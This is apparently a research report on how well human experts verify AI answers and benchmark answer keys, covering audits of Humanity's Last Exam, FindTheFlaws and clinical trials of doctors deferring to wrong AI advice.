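Matching experts to questions more closely may not be enough either. Borgohain and Mariathas describe an old finding in medicine, called case specificity, that how well a doctor does on one case is a poor guide to how well they do on the next. In a study of 6,342 medical students that they cite, about 80% of the variation in errors was at the level of the individual item. They report a similar figure for HealthBench, where 82% of the variation in verdicts was tied to neither the doctor nor the criterion. But that 82% includes real differences in the quality of the replies, as well as doctors' inconsistency, so it doesn't measure gaps in knowledge. The student result is better evidence that a specialty is only a rough guide to what someone knows.

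SciPredict's human baseline shows that close matching is also hard. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched questions in 33 subfields to experts' active research. But the published percentages for degrees, disciplines and countries all fit a group of 39 people, seven of them physicists, and physics alone had nine subfields and about 100 questions. The list of who answered what includes zoology among the specialties for quantum and atomic physics, software engineering for immunology, and educational technology for organic chemistry. Some of these people may have had a second specialty that the list leaves out, but it would still be a mistake to read the 20% average as the score of true specialists in all 33 subfields.

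The scores by discipline raise the same doubt. In an earlier version of the paper, Sehwag and colleagues report that the experts were right on 26.0% of the physics questions, 23.2% in biology and only 8.8% in chemistry. Chemistry was harder for many of the models too, but all 15 beat the experts there, compared with only one in physics. Poor matching in chemistry would explain this, but so would a small group of chemists who happened to do badly, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

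### Whether experts notice their limits

A poor match does less damage if the expert notices it. In SciPredict, experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, which gives some reason to hope that experts can notice a poor match.

The experts rated how feasible each question was, not how much they themselves knew, so their ratings don't establish that they know what they don't know. A chemist may see that no one could predict the yield of a new catalyst, yet fail to see that a colleague could easily answer some other question that the chemist can't. The models' results support this reading, because the models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated feasible, even though Sehwag and colleagues learned almost nothing from the models' own ratings. So the experts' ratings must partly reflect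 how predictable each experiment was for anyone. GPQA's outsiders faced questions that had knowable answers they didn't know, and SciPredict doesn't show whether people recognise that kind of limit.

In the BrainBench study, neuroscientists rated both their confidence and their expertise. Their confidence in an answer tracked whether it was right. The regression that Luo and colleagues fitted implies an accuracy of about 51% at the bottom of the confidence slider, which is about chance, and about 73% at the top. They rounded the slope heavily, so the second figure is rough. Self-rated expertise separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly, but the two comparisons differ because the one for confidence uses the ends of the scale and the one for expertise uses the top fifth. If a developer can ask only one question, "how sure are you of this verdict?" is probably more useful than "is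 this your field?", and it also identifies specialists who are judging an unfamiliar topic.

One expert's rating of how hard a question is can't replace another's. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten doctors judged models' answers to a core set of 200 items and rated how hard the questions were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.598 on whether the answers were correct but only 0.208 on difficulty. Some of the disagreement about difficulty may be noise, and some may reflect real differences between the doctors, because a question that is routine for a cardiologist can be hard for a surgeon. In either case, a developer who wants to know whether a question is beyond a judge's expertise has to ask that judge.

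### What declining does to the results

Experts sometimes avoid making a judgment even without an explicit option to abstain. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which simulated patients were more realistic. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 scenarios as "comparable", mostly ones outside gastroenterology. Agreement among the three was much higher on the other 19 scenarios than on the full set. *Think Like a Doctor* attributes the lower agreement on the full set to limited confidence outside the specialty, which seems plausible. But part of the increase comes automatically from excluding the ties, since a tie can't match a colleague's firm preference. "Comparable" was also the closest option to "I can't tell", so it's unclear which of those ratings meant that the patients seemed equally realistic.

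It helps to give judges a separate option to decline, because otherwise an unsure judge has to guess, and the developer can't tell the guess from a considered verdict. Suppose an expert is sure about 60% of answers and judges 95% of those correctly, but only 55% of the rest. He is 79% accurate if he has to judge every answer. If he declines whenever he is unsure, his verdicts are 95% accurate, and the developer knows which answers still need a judge.

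The price is coverage, and SciPredict suggests it can be steep. Let s be the share of questions that the experts gave the top feasibility rating. If they were right at least 5% of the time at every other rating, then their overall accuracy gives

0.20 ≥ 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s)

so s can be at most 0.20. Keeping only the most feasible questions would raise accuracy from 20% to 80%, but it would leave at least four fifths of the questions without an answer. One in five of the answers kept would still be wrong. Predicting new experiments is an unusually hard task, and an expert checking a finished answer should need to decline much less often.

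Dropping the questions that experts decline also leaves an easier set. The models did better on the questions that experts called feasible, so a developer who scores a model only on the remaining questions will tend to overrate it. It is safer to report the share of questions declined next to the score, and to send at least a sample of the declined questions to someone better placed to judge them. Paying contractors only for completed verdicts gives them a strong reason to guess, while paying them the same for declining gives them some reason to decline too often.

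## Reviewing proposed answers: errors that expert reviewers let through

An expert who checks a model's work sees a finished answer, usually with an argument for it, and has to decide whether to approve it. The best-documented case of experts doing this kind of review at scale is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, each with an answer and a rationale, and other experts reviewed them. Although people rather than models wrote the answers, the reviewers' task was much the same. Several teams have since looked for errors that the reviewers missed.

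### What the reviewers checked

Before human review, writers tested each question on frontier models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*. Human review then cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

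The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own domains. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, which its writer could use to improve it. In the second round, organisers and reviewers picked the best questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to establish that an answer was right. According to the preprint, they did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes, and their instructions suggested spending three to five minutes on each question. The *Nature* version omits the five-minute limit but confirms that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every rationale. GPQA's validators, by contrast, had to answer each question themselves, which takes longer but makes a wrong answer key much harder to overlook.

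Approval therefore meant that a question looked precise, difficult and well formed. A false acceptance rate also can't be calculated from HLE, because nobody knows how many wrong answers the reviewers saw. The audits can only estimate what share of the approved questions are faulty, which is the more important number for anyone who uses them.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the recorded answer is wrong. If the key is wrong, even a model that answers correctly will fail. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that the models "failed" 98% of those:

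wrong keys that get through = 70,000 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 3,430

share of the questions that get through = 3,430 / 13,000 ≈ 26%

The filter would raise the share of wrong answer keys from a hypothetical 5% to about 25%. However, the 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question after a writer had changed it. If each question had two attempts on average, the share would be about 13%, still well over twice the starting rate.

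The share of wrong keys rises as models improve. In the example, the other 9,570 questions that get through are sound questions that the models couldn't answer. If stronger models had solved half of those, wrong keys would make up 42% of what was left. The writers also had good reasons to keep trying until the models failed, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question.

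Reviewers can lower the share of wrong answer keys only by rejecting wrong keys more often than right ones. To lower it from 26% to 15%, they would have to be about twice as likely to accept a question with a right key as one with a wrong key. That is hard to do in five minutes when a question may need a day's work. Developers who pay experts to write problems that defeat a model apply the same filter, so they need to check the answers more strictly than they would for ordinary problems.

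### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions using independent experts and Crow, its AI agent for searching the scientific literature. It concluded that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points), or about 93 of them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported around half of the answers and that the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

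One disputed question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampule, a small sealed container of a drug. The date means how long the drug remains usable after someone opens the ampule in a sterile environment. The recorded answer is one hour. In the rationale, the writer cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of drug standards, and adds that using the ampule immediately is best practice but isn't the same as the one-hour limit. FutureHouse found that the chapter's one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and not to ampules, so the right answer is to use the ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse had also seen AI research tools make the same mistake after finding a misleading slide on a pharmacy regulator's website, and suspected that the slide may have misled the question's writer too.

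A reviewer could easily miss this error in five minutes, because the proposed answer cites the right rulebook, gives a definite number and argues against the obvious alternative. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the chapter and notice that it has different rules for vials and ampules. If a model had answered "immediately" during the initial filter, its correct answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

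An answer key can conflict with the literature and still be right. HLE deliberately includes questions based on its writers' laboratory experience, which other people may not be able to look up. A literature agent can also find a paper that contradicts an answer and miss a better one that supports it. FutureHouse used human experts partly to guard against this, but the 3.7-point margin probably doesn't allow for mistakes by the auditors.

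### One dissenter or a consensus

The HLE team replied with its own estimate, an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. It had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When the students found an apparent error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's writer until everyone agreed. The team made the estimate after two rounds of this, with revisions in between. The *Nature* article gives the sample size for each round as 200 questions and the preprint gives 300, so sampling error alone is four or five points either way.

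In a separate review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, the team had several experts check each question and found about 18% faulty. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as faulty. The low end of FutureHouse's 29% estimate, given its margin of error, is within about a point of that, so much of the apparent dispute comes from the counting rule.

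The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the questions. Suppose 15% of answer keys are wrong and three reviewers check every question. Each reviewer objects to 70% of the wrong keys and 5% of the correct ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for counting a question as faulty | Share of questions counted |
|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 27% |
| At least two object | 12% |
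| All three object | 5% |

The true error rate is 15%, but the same reviewers looking at the same questions could report 27% or 5%, depending on how their objections are counted. Counting every objection gives 27% because it includes too many mistaken ones, and requiring unanimity gives 5% because it discards most of the valid ones.

The HLE team argues that a lone dissenter is often missing something. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others hadn't thought of, and it settled the dispute in favour of the answer key. If every withdrawn objection was mistaken, 7 of every 25 questions that drew an objection had a correct answer key, so a developer should not throw out a question just because one expert objects to it. But some reviewers may have given way to a more confident writer, and the organisers had an interest in keeping their questions.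 The consensus rule also misses wrong answers that nobody objected to.

The team also argues that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers were wrong to look for a source supporting the answer. One disputed question asks what adult snakeflies, a predatory insect, have been recorded feeding on. FutureHouse found no good evidence for the listed answer, nectar. Several other options are species from New Zealand, where no snakefly has ever been found, so a test-taker might still reach nectar by elimination. The question might be good enough for a test, but training on it would teach a model a claim that may well be false. The argument doesn't apply to the ampule question, which asks for an exact answer.

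### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough re-examination and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the rationale separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions could stay as they were, and kept only 668. When a question was faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would take specialist knowledge, outside sources or assumptions that the project did not have. Each of these is labelled with the kind of expert it needs.

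Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 of the 2,500 questions (46%), but not all of those had wrong answers. They also revised questions with a correct answer if the rationale had a gap or the notation was garbled. In computer science, 95% of the faults they found in problem statements involved notation or terminology.

The models' scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. Scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the full text-only set, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. If scores on all the other questions stayed the same, then

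gain on the full set = share of questions changed × gain on the changed questions

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies that 26% of the questions had changed. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So Zhai and colleagues appear to have changed the problem or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of those changes only fixed the wording, so the share of questions with a corrected answer is lower, but the 689 uncertain questions surely contain some wrong answers too.

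In biology and medicine, Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the answers wrong among questions that failed the first check. If these subjects failed that check at the same rate as HLE as a whole, about 28% of all answers in them were wrong, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The match is partly luck, because Zhai and colleagues included medicine and questions with images, but it makes the 15.4% for the whole of HLE look rather low.

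The rationales were worse. Among questions that failed the first check, about two thirds of the rationales were invalid, both in mathematics and in biology and medicine. This doesn't affect ordinary HLE scores, which depend only on the final answer, but training a model on the rationales would teach it a lot of bad arguments, many of them for correct answers.

Higher scores don't prove that the repairs were right. Models suggested some of the repairs, and their disagreements with the key helped the experts decide which questions to recheck. If a repair moves the key towards the answer that models tend to give, scores will rise even when the models are wrong. The experts had the final say, which makes this less likely, but some of their decisions are debatable. For example, in speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often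 the second model should accept a draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because hardware computes the two roles differently and the results vary a little. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, as the formula requires. The change is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the check might well defend the original answer.

Other errors were less debatable. In one geometry question, trying a few small values of *n* showed that the recorded formula was wrong. A reviewer who had tested the formula instead of reading the argument for it might have caught the mistake within minutes.

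### Using model failures to find bad keys

Physics was one of the subjects in which Zhai and colleagues most often could not reach a verdict. Ansari and colleagues, who assigned each problem to a physicist from the right subfield, reached verdicts much more often. From a set of 202 text-only physics questions in HLE, they reviewed the 98 on which GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong in every attempt. They found that the question or its answer key was flawed in 86 cases, automatic grading had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in eight.

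At least 86 of the 202 questions, or 43%, were therefore faulty. The true number may be higher because nobody reviewed the questions where the model's answer matched the key. The 43% includes many questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption, not only those with wrong answers in the key. Removing the 86 faulty questions and grading again raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

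<br>

Experts also leave out things that seem too obvious to state. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 challenges from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, whether or not a model had failed them, and found faults in 21. One challenge is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins, but it doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Someone who always uses the same convention may not notice that the convention has to be stated.

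The same pattern appears in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection. Objections survived for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed (61%), 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and none of the 60 picked at random from those that every model had solved.

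Only 18 of those 65 keys were plainly wrong. One was out of date, 22 had an equally defensible alternative, and 24 belonged to ambiguous questions. No doctor took part, and the auditor may have made some of the same mistakes as the twelve models, so 61% may be too high. Most of the objections are still plausible, because the auditor had to reach its own answer before rating the key.

How strongly a model's failure suggests a wrong answer key depends on how the questions were chosen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined three statistics exams with a total of 73 multiple-choice questions. It checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other low-scoring questions were difficult, or relied on a picture or another question that the models couldn't see. Nobody had chosen these exams to defeat models, and results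 look more like HLE's when a test is chosen that way. For example, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images.

More refined methods look at the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. For example, if strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab used such signals to rank questions in nine tests, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the top 50. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that 81% of the items his method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

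These methods work well for choosing which questions experts should check first, but they can miss most of the flawed ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several such signals with expert review of 373 questions. Each signal flagged only two to four of the nine questions the experts had found flawed. Nine is a small sample, but a developer who removes only the flagged questions can't assume that the rest are sound.

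Models can also check a question and its answer key directly for mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit of a medical calculation test. Physicians reviewed seven of the errors it reported and agreed with all seven. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because an audit that was right only 65% of the time would still get seven out of seven about once in twenty tries.

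FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics run by Epoch AI. Another mathematician reviewed each problem blind and was supposed to check that the answer was correct, according to systems-analysis.ru. A second review of 35 problems still found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. A much larger AI-assisted review followed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all four tiers, together about 42% of the collection according to Tech Jack Solutions. The second human review had found faults in at most 23% of its sample. That sample was small and the two reviews may have used different standards, but the AI-assisted review probably found errors that two rounds of mathematicians would have missed.

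Errors in answer keys affect model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. In *From Small to Large*, removing all 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Stanford researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised. Strong models make so few real mistakes on easy questions that faulty keys and grading can determine their ranking.

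Errors are hardest to find this way when models make the same mistake as the answer key. Land found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels he had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%, so it may have seen the test in training. If most models have learned a wrong answer from the key, the question will look easy, and a model asked to audit it may approve the answer too. *From Small to Large* found no faults in its 60 questions that every model had solved, but a sample that small can't rule out a fault rate of up to about 5%, and the auditor was also a model. To find such errors, developers will have to pay experts to work through some of the questions that every model appears to get right, preferably without showing them the key.

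## Reading a model's argument in medicine, law and science

A long explanation gives an expert more chances to spot a mistake, but it can also persuade the expert that a wrong answer is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of long solutions and arguments, with notes on where they go wrong. OpenAI models from 2023 and early 2024 wrote most of the flawed ones, so most of the errors come from an older generation of AI. The collections are still among the best evidence on how well experts find errors in a model's argument.

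### Clinicians reading GPT-4's answers

The medical collection has 319 five-option questions from MedQA, a test built from American medical exams. Recchia and colleagues chose questions so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong by the answer key, the rate expected from guessing. For each question, two clinicians gave their own answers and assessed GPT-4's long answer. They could search the web but didn't see the key. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, far longer than the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did.

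One medical resident covered all 319 questions, and nine other doctors, mostly British general practitioners, split the second reading among them. Each of the ten matched the answer key on 51% to 59% of their questions.

When the doctors were wrong by the answer key, they had usually chosen the same answer as GPT-4. The published agreement rates imply that the resident matched GPT-4 on about 201 questions. GPT-4 was right on only 64 questions, so at least 137 of the shared answers were wrong. The resident got 153 questions wrong in all, so at least about 90% of those errors matched GPT-4's answer. For the other doctors, the figure was at least 108 of 147, or 73%. If they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options, it would have been about 25%.

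GPT-4's argument may have persuaded the doctors, or GPT-4 may have picked the option they were inclined to choose anyway. The answer key may also be wrong.

One of GPT-4's errors shows why such arguments are hard to judge. The question describes a woman on long-term treatment for a blood clot and asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway that her drug targets. GPT-4 gave a largely accurate account of the available drugs and chose factor X. A clinician noticed that the answer did not account for her blood tests, in which only one of two standard clotting times was prolonged. That result pointed to the pathway that starts with factor VII. A reader checking GPT-4's statements one at a time could easily have missed this, because the main fault was an omission.

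Neither clinician matched the key on 97 questions, compared with about 71 expected if their misses had been independent. The two clinicians gave the same answer on 60.8% of all the questions, but on only 51.8% of the 222 where at least one matched the key. They therefore gave the same answer, different from the key, on about 79 of the 97.

Agreement that strong could mean the answer key is wrong, especially since choosing questions a model fails also picks out questions with faulty keys. It could also come from the doctors' training, because most had learned British practice and the questions assume American standards. Both clinicians had also read the same GPT-4 answer, which may have led them to the same mistake. Recchia and colleagues labelled all 97 questions unreliable and left them out of their later tests.

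A further clinician judged each GPT-4 answer to the remaining 222 questions. These clinicians accepted 55.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.1% of the correct ones. Their judgments were right 57.7% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time. The false acceptance rate has a sampling margin of about eight percentage points. Some acceptances may also have been counted as false because the answer key was wrong, although at least one earlier clinician had agreed with the key on each question.

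### Telling clinicians that the model is usually wrong

For the first 149 questions, the clinicians didn't know that Recchia and colleagues had picked questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Before the last 170, they learned that GPT-4 got only 20% of the set right.

| | First 149 questions | Last 170 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resident agrees with GPT-4 | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Resident agrees with the key | 45.6% | 57.6% |
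| Other doctors agree with GPT-4 | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Other doctors agree with the key | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The resident seems to have become more sceptical. If GPT-4 was right on 20% of the questions in each part, the resident accepted at least 61% of its wrong answers before the warning and at least 47% after it. The resident may therefore have accepted about half of the wrong answers even while knowing that four answers in five were wrong.

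The warning may not have caused the change, because it always came after question 149. By then the resident had read 149 of GPT-4's answers and may have learned its patterns, or the later questions may have been easier. The other doctors did no better on the later questions, which is weak evidence that those questions weren't easier. But each of them answered only 34 to 70 questions, so the earlier and later questions may have gone to different doctors. Their results also don't show that the warning had no effect on them. The resident's agreement with the key rose about 12 points more than theirs did, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

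A warning like this can also make experts less accurate when the model is usually right. Suppose it makes an expert reject ten percentage points more of both the wrong answers and the correct ones. The expert's accuracy rises by six points if 80% of the answers are wrong, but falls by more than nine if only 4% are. The expert catches more errors in both cases, so whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does.

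### Sentences that only one expert flags

Recchia and colleagues also had experts review arguments sentence by sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both answers to 113 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Reviewers flagged any sentence that was illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed. Each argument had two reviewers in surgery and Lojban and three in law.

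| Domain | Sentences flagged once | Flagged at least twice | Flagged at least twice, as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, two reviewers | 479 | 598 | 56% |
| Law, three reviewers | 103 | 196 | 66% |
| Lojban, two reviewers | 308 | 1,102 | 78% |

The lawyers look more consistent than the surgical reviewers only because there were three of them and two flags were enough for a sentence to count. The published kappa for all three lawyers, 0.518, implies that they unanimously flagged about 119 sentences. Any two of them would therefore both have flagged about 55% of the sentences that either had flagged, almost the same as in surgery.

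The Lojban reviewers agreed more partly because they flagged nearly two thirds of the sentences they read, so they would often have flagged the same one by chance. Their agreement was still higher after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.658 against 0.577 in surgery. The model's claims about grammar may have been easier to settle than its claims about treatment.

When only one reviewer flags a sentence, the other may have missed an error, or the flag may be a false alarm. The surgical counts fit both explanations. If the reviewers never raised false alarms and caught errors independently, about 49% of the sentences were flawed, each reviewer caught 71% of those, and both missed about 96. If instead they caught every error, only 23% of the sentences were flawed, and each reviewer wrongly flagged about 15% of the sound ones. A developer who discards the 479 single flags would lose real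 errors in the first case and remove false alarms in the second.

The two surgical reviewers may have disagreed partly because they knew different things, since one was a surgical resident and the other a general practitioner. Reviewers can also understand a sentence in the same way but disagree about whether it is bad enough to flag. One Lojban expert flagged a sentence about word order because it implied that only one order was possible, while granting that it was "not necessarily false". If reviewers are asked to explain each flag, as Recchia and colleagues did, a third expert can assess their reasons.

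### Experts compared with models

Recchia and colleagues then compared experts with five AI models. Except in programming, the expert figures come from people who had not done the original reviews. The surgery figure is based on the majority vote of three clinicians, and the others are based on one expert per item.

| What the experts judged | Wrong items accepted | Correct items rejected | Expert accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
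|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole medical answers | 55.6% | 8.1% | 57.7% | 84.2% |
| Sentences on surgery | 10.3% | 8.5% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Sentences on law | 18.4% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Sentences on Lojban | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92.3% | 83.7% |
| Computer programs | 2.2% | 0.9% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores may not reflect how current models perform. On these tasks, the best of them already matched the experts in surgery and law and far outscored the clinicians on whole medical answers. But MedQA was public, so some of its questions may have been in the models' training data.

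The sentence scores overstate everyone's accuracy, because Recchia and colleagues dropped every sentence that had only one flag. This removed 36 of the 204 sentences in the surgical sample. If the three clinicians had done no better than chance on those 36, their accuracy on all 204 would have been about 84%.

The programming figures compare one programmer with another, so strictly speaking they measure agreement rather than accuracy. But programmers who rejected a program had to supply an input on which it failed, and running the program can settle most disputes, whereas no similar test exists for an argument about surgery.

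An expert can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. The legal expert marked 81.6% of the flawed sentences as flawed, but identified the same error as the original reviewers in only 58.7%. Clinicians judging whole medical answers identified the recorded error 34.4% of the time. The programmers did worst, identifying the error 26.4% of the time in explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for bad reasons. An AI grader decided whether the experts' descriptions of the errors matched the recorded ones, so some apparent failures may be differences in wording. A developer who trains a model on experts' explanations still has reason to check those explanations separately from the verdicts.

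For science, Recchia and colleagues had 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates, re-check the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The experts disputed seven questions, or 3.5%, several of which an original GPQA validator had also doubted. The true error rate is probably higher, because the experts started from the recorded answer and a worked solution and didn't have to solve the questions blind. For three other questions, they confirmed only that the rewritten solution added no new errors and declined to say whether the original was correct.

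The same experts edited deliberately flawed solutions to make the errors subtler. Nobody measured how well other scientists could find them. *FindTheFlaws* reports an "expert baseline" of 73.8% for locating the first error in these solutions, but the figure comes from an AI model that was also given the correct solution. The fifth collection, of 95 mostly mathematical problems with planted errors, has the same kind of baseline.

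### Whether explanations help experts or mislead them

Every clinician in *FindTheFlaws* had access to GPT-4's argument, so its effect on them is unknown. Randomised trials can measure such effects, but most of them study doctors making a diagnosis with AI advice rather than grading the AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with serious errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According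 to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so part of the difference may come from missing out on good advice. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors defer more, but found no study that had tested this directly.

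In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of GPT-4's explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

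Some of that 7.2-point gain probably came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It also didn't seem to make wrong diagnoses more persuasive, since radiologists followed about 30% of them with or without it. They followed 80% when GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and both its first choice and its explanation were wrong. These figures come from only a handful of cases.

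Citations may influence experts more than reasoning does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them AI answers with sources. The doctors rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

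In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors abandoned their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. When the doctor started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, the doctor switched in 77% of cases with perceived support and 34% without.

Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it in the source. Trusting a supportive citation was also usually sensible, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. But a citation gives the least protection when a wrong answer comes with a source that appears to support it, which is the case where a developer most needs protection.

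In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 crowd workers a model's reasoning about moral situations, often with an error added. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the arguments with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound arguments. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral one, though this drop may partly reflect fewer false alarms. These readers were not credentialed experts, but the question about clotting factors suggests that experts are likely to miss omissions too.

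### Warnings, research and AI critiques

Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, to build trust. Experts judging a frontier model may likewise read dozens of correct answers before a wrong one.

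A warning about a particular answer may help more than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score, based on the average from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

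The trial tested the notice and the traffic light together. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because a doctor can't use a general accuracy figure to decide which recommendation to doubt. But the light is based only on AI models' assessments, so if those models share ChatGPT's mistake, it will turn green for a wrong answer.

More time for research doesn't necessarily correct a false first impression. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), led by two of the *FindTheFlaws* researchers, tested 106 freelancers without expertise. They saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, and were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even though some of them were offered a $15 bonus for each correct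 answer.

The freelancers ended up about 74% accurate, while GPT-4 alone was 75% accurate. Ten others who did the research without AI averaged 73%, and two of those ten beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten is too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4's answers can't have helped the typical freelancer much. Half of the 106 also received a GPT-4-written list of points to check but did no better than the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of those points were likely to help.

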